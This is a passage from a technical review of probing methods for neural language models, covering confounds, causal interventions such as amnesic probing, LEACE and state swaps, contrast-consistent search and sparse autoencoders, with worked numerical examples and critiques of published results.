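The first term of the loss makes the outputs add up to one, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. Burns and colleagues often reached more than 80 percent accuracy with this loss. But a probe can also reduce it to zero by outputting 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did nearly that, with average outputs of 0.990 and 0.012 at one layer and an accuracy of 57 percent. They had tried to hide the negation by standardising the hidden states of each group, as Burns and colleagues had done. In a labelled dataset, the better remedy is to include both true and false negations.

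Splitting the data by word or topic tests whether a probe has memorised particular items, but it exposes a confound only if the confound differs across the split. Azaria and Mitchell's topics differed in vocabulary, but all used affirmative sentences, so leaving out one topic could not reveal the problem with negation. Likewise, leaving out one language in the proficiency study would not necessarily reveal that longer essays tend to get higher ratings in every language.

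Text-only baselines show how well easy cues predict the label. A high baseline score doesn't prove that the probe uses the same cues, since the hidden states may let it solve the task another way. Wang, Wei and colleagues needed the rewritten requests to show that their probes did rely on phrasing. A low baseline score rules out only the cues the baseline could use. A baseline built on word counts, for example, can't detect a confound in word order.

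The most demanding check is to test the probe on a dataset that someone else built in a different way, because that dataset is less likely to share an unnoticed confound. Wang, Qiu and colleagues' grammaticality probes passed such a test: they were trained on randomly damaged sentences and also worked on BLiMP. A probe can still pass by learning a confound that both datasets share, as datasets of affirmative true and false statements do.

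A probe that performs poorly may still have found a useful direction but the wrong threshold. When Azaria and Mitchell tested their probes on 245 statements that OPT had written itself, the best accuracy was only 64 percent, partly because the probes classified about 70 percent of the statements as true. Using 30 percent of the statements to choose a new threshold raised the best accuracy on the rest to 71 percent. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, reporting it keeps readers from mistaking a wrong threshold for a loss of information.

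If the AUC also falls, training a second probe on the new dataset can help locate the problem. If the second probe succeeds on held-out examples where the first failed, the hidden states contain information that predicts the new labels, but the first probe's direction does not capture it. The second probe may have learned a confound of its own, so it needs the same checks.

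## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can read a property perfectly from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that property. In the example with "key" and "dog", making a noun plural changes only the first coordinate. If the model's next step used only the second coordinate, a probe would still distinguish singular from plural every time, but changing a noun's number would not change the output. The untrained Pythia model also contained enough information for a probe to name the recipient of an object, before the model had learned to predict anything.

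To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. The first researchers to ask what a network computes hoped to find the answer with probes alone.

### Diagnostic classifiers

Hupkes and colleagues called their probes diagnostic classifiers because they wanted to diagnose how a network solves a task. Their recurrent network read bracketed sums one symbol at a time. It could have calculated the answer recursively, by working out each inner bracket and storing the outer result for later, or cumulatively, by keeping a running total of the whole expression and adding or subtracting each number as it arrived. After reading the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive procedure has the value −1, and the cumulative procedure has 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

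The researchers trained linear probes to predict both values after every symbol. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and at 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another probe predicted with 93 percent accuracy, on expressions of that length, whether the network should currently be adding or subtracting. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative procedure. The fit was poor for expressions whose brackets nest to the right, and the cumulative procedure does not explain why.

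Comparing two procedures is better evidence than a single high score, but it shows only that the running total is present at each step, not that later steps depend on it. A direct test would be to raise the running total by 2 halfway through an expression and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Changing a state with the probe's gradient

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) intervened in this way on an LSTM language model. They tested whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one when other words separated the verb from its subject. The test contained 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type.

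They first trained probes to predict the verb's number from the model's states. In the upper layer's memory cell (a second vector that an LSTM carries from word to word), accuracy averaged 91 percent on sentences where the model chose the right verb and 65 percent where it chose the wrong one. In the second group, number was already harder to read at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. The researchers therefore changed the states at the subject:

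h′ = h − η ∇E(h)

Here E is the probe's error compared with the correct number, ∇E is its gradient with respect to the state, and η is a step size, set to 0.5. For a logistic probe, the gradient of the usual loss is (p − z)w, where z is the correct label, 0 or 1. So the state moves along the probe's direction w, and further when the probe is more wrong. After this change, the model processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

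Before the intervention, the model gave "suggest" a slightly higher log-probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75) in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". After it, "suggest" fell to −6.44 and "suggests" rose to −5.69. Accuracy increased from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on the natural sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on the nonsense ones.

Giulianelli and colleagues describe this as a very large effect, but on 41 sentences it amounts to three more correct answers. A gain of three would not be significant by McNemar's test, even if no other answer changed. The nonsense sentences provide more evidence, with about 18 more correct answers out of 369, but they are far from independent because they include nine variants of each original sentence.

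The intervention also uses the correct answer, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model could have found the number by itself. It does support the narrower conclusion that the probe's direction affects which verb the model predicts. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes had picked up features the model uses.

Information that a model can use may not determine its output in a particular case. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) examined a network trained to restore the suffixes of Basque words. Probes could recover much of the information needed for the right suffix even when the network predicted a wrong one.

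### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a network keeps a property that is useless for its task. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their data came from MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs.

They built three control datasets by keeping only the pairs in which a property had the same value in both sentences. One contained 69,652 pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help the network choose an answer. The other two contained only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) or only singular objects (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained the same networks on ordinary MultiNLI samples of equal size. These datasets change the original model's training data, whereas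 Hewitt and Liang's control tasks change the probe's labels.

The probes then had to distinguish the two values of each property in the data of Conneau and colleagues. The table gives their accuracy in percent (chance is 50), first after ordinary training and then after training with the property held constant.

| Encoder | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
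| LSTM, average of states | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, largest values | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

No gap exceeds 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, accuracy on tense for the LSTM with largest values dropped from 78.3 to 62.9 percent. Even with random starting vectors, holding tense constant made hardly any difference, with accuracy at 61.5 percent compared with 61.1 percent after ordinary training.

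The control datasets still varied somewhat in tense, because only the main verb had to be in the past tense and the automatic labels agreed with those of Conneau and colleagues for just 89 percent of sentences. This variation was very unlikely to be as useful as the variation in ordinary text.

The normally trained encoders may still have used tense. The probe's score was the same whether or not training could have rewarded using tense, so we cannot tell from the score whether they did.

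Ravichander and colleagues isolated the effect more cleanly with an artificial task. They trained a network to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a c at a random place that did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. In networks with fewer units, the probe's accuracy fell while accuracy on the task stayed the same, which suggests that networks retain useless information partly because they have room for it.

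### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removal. If BERT needs a word's part of speech to predict the word, removing that information should make its predictions worse. They removed it with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method introduced by Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) in *Null It Out*. The experiment has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
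2. Project the probe's direction w out of every state, with h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w. The new state scores zero along w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed states and project out its direction too. Repeat until a probe's held-out accuracy is within one point of always choosing the most common class.
4. Pass the changed states to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.
5. Start again from the original states, remove the same number of random directions, and compare.

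With more than two classes, a probe has one weight vector per class, and each round removes the directions of all these vectors. The projections from all rounds multiply into a single matrix, P = P_m … P_1 P_0. More than one round is needed because several directions often carry part of the same information.

In the worked example, one round is enough if w is the difference in means, (2, 0). The projection sets the first coordinate to zero, so "key" and "keys" both become (0, 2), and "dog" and "dogs" both become (0, 0). The singular and plural classes now coincide, so no probe of any kind can separate them. The topic is still easy to read from the second coordinate.

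Elazar and colleagues first removed properties from the top layer of BERT-base while the input still included the word to be predicted. The model's accuracy before any removal was 94 percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
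| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that is present but unused at this point in the model. A probe finds them with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, compared with about 59 percent for always choosing the more common class, but removing this information slightly improves word prediction. Earlier layers may still use it.

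For coarse parts of speech, removing the property lowers word-prediction accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions does. The dependency result is much weaker than the drop from 94 to 7 percent suggests, because removing 738 random directions from BERT-base's 768 dimensions lowers accuracy nearly as much. As a further control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for dependency labels, so the dependency projections had also removed other information.

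Elazar and colleagues also reported a rank correlation close to zero between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction. But the correlation covers only six properties and uses raw accuracy, which is high for named entities largely because most words aren't part of one. If the properties are ranked instead by how far the probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the most common class, the correlation is about 0.77. Ranking the properties by the drop in word prediction accuracy also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. The results for these six properties therefore can't establish whether probe scores track importance, although the result for phrase boundaries does show that a high score doesn't guarantee importance.

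The researchers repeated the experiment with the word hidden, as in BERT's training. Removing coarse parts of speech reduced accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 percent, while removing random directions reduced it only to 54.6. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It dropped from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 on nouns. In some sentences, the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say". Such mistakes would be expected from a model that lacks information about which part of speech belongs in the gap, and they are more convincing evidence than the overall drop.

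Removal can also show where in the network a property matters. When the word was visible, removing coarse part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11, although a probe could read that information with over 80 percent accuracy at every layer. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech in the lowest layers, but they measured where information became extractable. When the word was hidden, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12.

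However, a small effect at an early layer is hard to interpret because later layers can rebuild the removed information. When Elazar and colleagues left the word visible and removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### When removal takes out the wrong thing

Amnesic probing relies on the probe's direction being the property's direction. The worked example shows what happens if it isn't. Projecting out the direction that logistic regression finds, (2, 1), moves the states to these positions:

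| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| key | (1, 2) | (−0.6, 1.2) |
| keys | (3, 2) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| dog | (2, 0) | (0.4, −0.8) |
| dogs | (4, 0) | (0.8, −1.6) |

All four states now lie on one line, where number and topic are mixed. The best threshold on that line still classifies three of the four words correctly by number, so the procedure may continue. A second round removes the only remaining direction, and the information about topic with it. A model that used only the topic would then fail, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had relied on number.

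Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use features other than the property it is meant to detect, even when the property's features alone allow 100 percent accuracy. In their theorem, some coordinates represent the property and others represent the main task. A widest-margin probe will put weight on the task's coordinates if these also separate the classes among the examples nearest the boundary, because using both sets widens the margin.

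To test this, they needed a model that certainly did not use the property. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the property, so that nothing in training would favour relying on it. In one experiment, the task was to recognise contradictions in MultiNLI, and the property was the presence of negative words such as "nobody". Removing the property should have had no effect on such a classifier.

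INLP reduced the MultiNLI classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. On two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60 percent under the same condition. On an artificial task, where the property was sentence length, accuracy fell to 50 percent even without a correlation, though more slowly. By the standard of amnesic probing, all these classifiers would have counted as using the property.

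Stopping early did not solve the problem. By the time accuracy first dropped on the artificial task, where task and property labels agreed in 80 percent of examples, changing a sentence's length altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The first rounds had mixed the two kinds of feature and made a previously sound classifier depend on length.

Comparing with random directions would probably not expose these false alarms. If the probe puts weight on the task's features, the procedure removes them, which does more damage than removing the same number of random directions. Kumar and colleagues instead recommend running any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property.

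### Erasing a property in one step

Repeating the projection causes part of the damage, and one projection can be enough. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out the difference in means once in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds of INLP in an earlier study, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

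Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same average hidden state. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's average state. If all classes share that average state, the classifier's output there is the same for every class, and guessing that output every time does at least as well as the classifier.

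Many edits can make the averages equal. LEACE is the linear edit (with a constant shift) that changes the states least on average. For two classes, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − θ · [θᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [θᵀΣ⁻¹θ]

where θ is the difference in means, μ is the average of all the states and Σ is their covariance. The edit measures the property along Σ⁻¹θ, the tilted direction that is good for classifying. It then moves the state along θ, the direction in which the property changes it.

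In the worked example, LEACE moves "key" and "keys" to their midpoint, (2, 2), and "dog" and "dogs" to theirs, (3, 0). The difference between the two topics remains (1, −2). Setting every word's first coordinate to the average, 2.5, would also equalise the classes, but it would change that difference to (0, −2), and the average squared change would be 1.25 instead of the 1 with LEACE.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to repeat the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. With 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE's effect was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, while INLP's effect peaked at layer 6. The LEACE peak matches the one Elazar and colleagues had found at layer 11 with the word visible.

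They then erased parts of speech at every layer of larger models, which INLP could not do without reducing the output to gibberish. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older one-step eraser, which does not correct for correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the eraser.

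Erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised Pythia 6.9B's loss from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their frequencies alone. Losing only that information should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so the edits probably also removed related information or produced states that the later layers could not process properly. The experiment is good evidence that the models depend on something in the erased directions, but it does not reliably show how much they depend on part of speech.

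LEACE also does not solve the problem of correlated labels. If most plural examples are about dogs, LEACE removes some information about topic along with grammatical number. SPLINCE, a later method described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), equalises the class averages while preserving the states' covariance with the main task's label. This helps only if the researcher knows which other property to protect.

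Making the class averages equal does not hide all the information either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, which still uses LEACE as its main eraser, points out that a linear score can still rank the classes. Suppose three singular nouns score 0, 0 and 3, and three plural nouns all score 1. Both classes average 1, but the plural scores higher in two thirds of the singular-plural pairs. A non-linear network may be able to use more of what remains. *Shielded Representations* (2023) therefore follows the gradients of a non-linear probe instead of removing whole directions, though an eraser built around one kind of probe may not stop another kind from finding the information.

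### Swapping states between minimal pairs

Erasure can produce a state that no real sentence would produce. The two sentences in a minimal pair have different values of the property, so the experimenter can instead replace only the part of the first sentence's state that encodes the property with the same part from the second, and see whether the model's prediction changes to match.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a benchmark for such swaps from 29 tasks, nearly all adapted from SyntaxGym. Both members of each pair are grammatical beginnings of sentences that call for different next words. "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". If b is the first member, s is the second, and a is a direction of length 1, the swap is

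f*(b, s) = f(b) + (a · f(s) − a · f(b)) a

where f gives the hidden state at a chosen layer and word. The new state has the second sentence's value along a and is otherwise the same as the first sentence's.

For "dog" and "dogs" in the worked example, swapping along (1, 0) turns (2, 0) into (4, 0), the state for "dogs". Swapping along the logistic direction (2, 1), scaled to length 1, gives (3.6, 0.8). This state belongs to neither word, and its second coordinate has moved towards that of "keys", but a probe using the logistic direction would still classify it as plural with full confidence.

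Arora and colleagues measured the effect as a log odds-ratio:

log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p*(y_s) / p*(y_b) ]

Here y_b and y_s are next words that suit the two members, such as "is" and "are". The model's probability is p before the swap and p* after it. If "is" has probability 0.8 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, and the swap exchanges these values, the ratio is 8 × 8 = 64 and its natural logarithm is about 4.2. A swap with no effect scores 0.

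They compared seven ways of choosing the direction. For each task, they fitted the directions on 400 examples and tested them on 100 others, at every layer and several positions in the sentence. Only distributed alignment search (DAS) used the model's output during training, adjusting the direction a to make the swap produce y_s as reliably as possible.

DAS could therefore succeed by finding any direction that forces the desired output. To test for this, the researchers replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones, so that DAS had to make the model produce "dog" for one class and "give" for the other. They subtracted the effect on this control from the effect on the real task and called the difference selectivity, after Hewitt and Liang. The table gives results for two Pythia models, averaged over all tasks.

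| Direction | Effect, 1B | Selectivity, 1B | Effect, 6.9B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means (two clusters) | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Direction of greatest variance | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
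| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Selectivity can be greater than the effect because a swap may push the arbitrary words the wrong way.

The probe's directions clearly influence the output. In the 1B model, their effect of 3.66 means that a typical swap multiplies the odds of the other verb or word by about 39. DAS has a much larger effect, but most of its advantage disappears with the control, and the probe is more selective in both models. DAS even found effects in a model with random weights, which had learned no grammar. A large change in output therefore does not by itself show that an intervention has found the model's own mechanism.

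The choice of linear method also matters. Linear discriminant analysis had hardly more effect than a random direction, although it uses the same class means as the difference in means. Its direction is tilted away from that difference, which may help it classify but make it bad for changing states. But logistic regression can also tilt, and it had a larger effect than the difference in means. The comparison slightly favored logistic regression, because Arora and colleagues reported the better of two logistic probes for all but the smallest models.

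Swaps can also trace how a property reaches the output. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" allows the sentence to continue with "any", whereas "The" would call for "some". In the 1B model, the negation affects the output first through the state at "that", then through the state at "has" in the middle layers, and finally through the state at "landed". Early in training, after 1,000 steps, the effect was mostly at the two ends of the sentence. Over the next 2,000 steps, "has" became important, and then "that". DAS found larger effects than the linear probes throughout, but the two methods largely agreed on which positions mattered most at each layer.

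## Properties chosen in advance, and methods that need no labels

Interventions test whether a model uses a property, but someone has to choose the property first. Minimal pairs, control tasks and description length also start from a chosen property. These checks can make a probe's score easier to interpret, but they can't reveal a property that nobody thought to label.

Belinkov points out two consequences. Researchers mostly probe for properties annotated in existing datasets, which often cover only English and a few properties. They also choose properties they already expect to matter for the model's task, which may bias their conclusions.

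Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe probing as part of a concept-based approach, in which a researcher proposes a concept and then looks for parts of the network that correspond to it. The alternative is to break the network into parts and then work out what each part does. In one of their examples, a small transformer trained on modular addition learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Anyone who had expected it to add the digits and carry, as a person might, would have probed for carried digits, which the network did not use.

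### Finer categories from coarse labels

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, kept the labels but made them much coarser. In one task, they trained their probe to tell named entities (people, places, dates and so on) from other noun phrases, using labels that didn't give the type of entity.

The probe has N internal categories, each with its own weight vector w_i, and adds up the evidence from all of them:

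S = Σ e^(w_i · h), p = S / (1 + S)

Here h is the phrase's vector and p is the probability that the phrase is an entity. With two categories that score 2 and −1, S = 7.39 + 0.37 = 7.76 and p = 0.89. The category that scores 2 contributes 95 percent of S, so the probe assigns the phrase to it.

Such a probe could put every entity into one category and still recognise entities. Michael and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the loss, one for spreading phrases unevenly over the 32 categories and one for assigning a phrase to a category with low confidence.

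They compared the resulting categories with the annotators' types, using a version of F1 designed for clusters. For entities in BERT-large, the score was 0.48, compared with 0.23 for putting all entities into one category and 0.87 for an ordinary probe trained on the types. For grammatical relations, the corresponding scores were 0.22, 0.11 and 0.84. A probe trained on detailed labels can thus extract many distinctions that hardly emerge without those labels, so its high score is not evidence that the hidden states naturally group the same way.

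The probe found a clear category of people in ELMo's hidden states, but in BERT's it grouped people with places and nationalities. In both models, it separated small numbers, up to about seven, from larger ones and grouped the small ones with ordinals such as "third". The annotators had used a single type for all cardinal numbers, so a probe trained on their labels could not have found this split.

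Michael and colleagues regard a recognisable category as strong evidence because it has to form without labels for that category. However, the penalties in their method influence how many categories appear, and the combined penalties lowered accuracy at recognising entities from 96 to 88 percent.

### Clustering the hidden states

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, added labels only after grouping the hidden states. They took about 210,000 words in context from news articles and computed each word's hidden state in BERT-base. They then repeatedly merged similar clusters of states until 1,000 remained. Annotators examined 279 clusters from the top layer and judged 243 (87 percent) meaningful.

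Many clusters were finer than standard tags. One contained decimals used as percentages and a closely related one contained decimals used for sums of money, although a part-of-speech tagger labels both as numbers. Another cluster grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", a possible gender bias that a part-of-speech probe could not have revealed.

Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching an existing label if the label applied to at least 90 percent of the cluster's words. Only 30 percent of the 1,000 clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, rising to 50 percent when the researchers merged the tags into nine broad classes. Of the 174 labels the annotators created, 152 concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax. The researchers had excluded grammatical words such as "the" before clustering, which may partly explain the imbalance.

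The 87 percent figure is less impressive because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns almost as often in sentences selected using random directions in BERT. An interpretable cluster is good evidence that similar words have similar hidden states, but weak evidence that BERT uses the cluster as a category.

Clustering also assigns each word in context to exactly one group. The hidden state of a plural noun that names a place and starts a sentence goes into a single cluster, even if the model represents these three properties separately.

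### Contrast-consistent search

Another way to avoid labels is to use the structure of a contrastive dataset. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used minimal pairs made from yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One member of each pair must be true and the other false, but the method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), doesn't require labels showing which is true.

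The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each text. They subtracted the average state of the "Yes" texts from every "Yes" state, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect the answer word. The probe then turned each state into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimised the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

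The first term measures consistency (the outputs should add up to one) and the second measures confidence. These are the values for some possible outputs:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A probe could achieve zero loss by answering 0.5 to everything if there were no confidence term, or by calling every text false if there were no consistency term. The last row shows a small flaw in the loss. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.8 are as far from summing to one as outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, but they get a lower loss, so the loss favours probabilities that are too low. Later studies use a symmetric version, which gives 0.02 in both cases.

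For a new question, the probe's answer is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. But the method doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false, because a probe with every answer reversed is just as consistent. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy. The evaluation therefore used labels to choose between the two readings, and no probe could score below 50 percent.

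Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2 percent accurate after an adjustment that made the models choose each answer equally often, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt than the models' own answers did.

Burns and colleagues then placed wrongly answered questions before the real ones, to make the models continue with wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS remained accurate, going from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. They designed CCS for cases like this, where the hidden states still contain the right answer when the output is wrong, but the evidence here comes from only one model.

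### What else is consistent

CCS assumes that few properties other than truth behave consistently across a statement and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h(q) be such a property, with values 0 and 1, and define a probe by

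p⁺ = h(q), p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The two outputs always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. For example, h(q) could be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters.

The proof shows that these probes would be optimal, but it doesn't show that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes then did no better than chance at predicting whether a review was positive. Many predicted the added word perfectly and others did not, although the only difference between the probes was their random starting weights.

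The successful probes must have used a direction that combines the last word with the answer, so that "positive" scores high after one word and low after the other. A probe that only detected the word "Banana" would give both members of a pair the same output, because both end in the same word, and the consistency term would penalise that.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion of the review from a character called Alice, who was described as an expert whose answers everybody copied. CCS learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Because everybody copied her answers, her opinion helped predict the next word, which probably made it prominent in the hidden states. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

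A third version described Alice's general attitude but did not give her opinion of each text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still learned the answer she would give. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in better methods, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. They designed their prompts to create a distraction, so the experiments don't show how often CCS fails on ordinary data.

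*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes, as a remedy, grouping similar hidden states and standardising each group separately. If the groups correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", subtracting each group's average removes the average difference between them. This improved accuracy in several settings, but it might not remove a distraction that doesn't produce separate groups.

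### Contrast consistency as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, investigated why CCS works when it does. They trained it on nine datasets with Llama 2 7B, from 30 random starts each. On statements about cities, accuracy was 99 percent every time. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 percent.

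They then removed the confidence term, but altered the training so that the probe could no longer output 0.5 for everything. Accuracy was still poor, so the term must do more than prevent that solution. Schouten and Bloem found that it pushes the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. Along a direction with almost no variation, every score is close to zero, so every pair is trivially consistent.

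They concluded that the scores of a pair should cancel out *relative to* how much the states vary in that direction. One of their two versions amounts to finding the direction θ of length 1 that minimises

Σ_i (θ · h_i⁺)(θ · h_i⁻)

where h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the centred hidden states of pair i. Scores of 2 and −2 contribute −4 to the sum, scores of 0.1 and −0.1 contribute only −0.01, and scores of 2 and 2 contribute +4. The best direction is therefore one that separates the members of each pair widely and in opposite directions. It is an eigenvector of a matrix computed from the pairs, so the solution doesn't depend on a random start.

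The new method matched CCS on datasets where CCS was reliable, and on the others it scored between CCS's best and worst runs. It also gives a ranked series of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the dataset probably isolates a single property, whereas several large eigenvalues mean that the pairs differ in more than one way.

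On COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two eigenvalues stood out. The direction with the largest eigenvalue predicted the right answer hardly better than chance. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that this direction separated unpleasant answers ("His guests went hungry") from pleasant ones ("His guests were gracious"). The second direction predicted the right answer with 70 percent accuracy, slightly better than the best run of CCS.

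This makes the objection to CCS a way to test the dataset, because the distracting property now appears as a separate direction. But the eigenvalues don't show which direction represents truth, and Schouten and Bloem needed labels to identify it. They named the sentiment direction by looking at its most extreme examples, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown that interpreting a direction this way is risky.

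### How a sparse autoencoder works

CCS does without labels, but the pairs still specify a contrast. A sparse autoencoder needs neither labels nor pairs, only a large collection of hidden states. It is a small network that converts each state h into a longer list of feature values z and then tries to rebuild the state from them. In the notation of Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, with ReLU as the non-linear function, the two steps are

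z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where the W's are learned matrices and the b's are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding value in z measures how active that feature is. A common form of the loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder has rebuilt the state. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore encourages the autoencoder to rebuild each state from a few of its thousands or even millions of features. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest values.

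Researchers developed this method partly because it needs no labels and partly because single coordinates of a hidden state often respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues explain this overlap by the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more properties than it has coordinates, as long as few of those properties are present at once.

Suppose that two coordinates have to represent three properties, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first coordinate responds to all three. An encoder that scores a state along each direction and replaces negative scores with zero can still separate them:

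| Properties present | Hidden state | Feature values |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one property is present, it can be read perfectly. When two are present, each is read at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The method therefore relies on sparsity. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, can't recover the three directions because it never finds more directions than there are coordinates.

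With suitable labels, a linear probe could find any of the three directions in the example. Superposition is a reason not to interpret coordinates one by one, but a linear probe doesn't do that, so superposition by itself is no reason to prefer an autoencoder when researchers already know what to look for. The special advantage of an autoencoder is that nobody has to list the properties before training.

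### Naming the features

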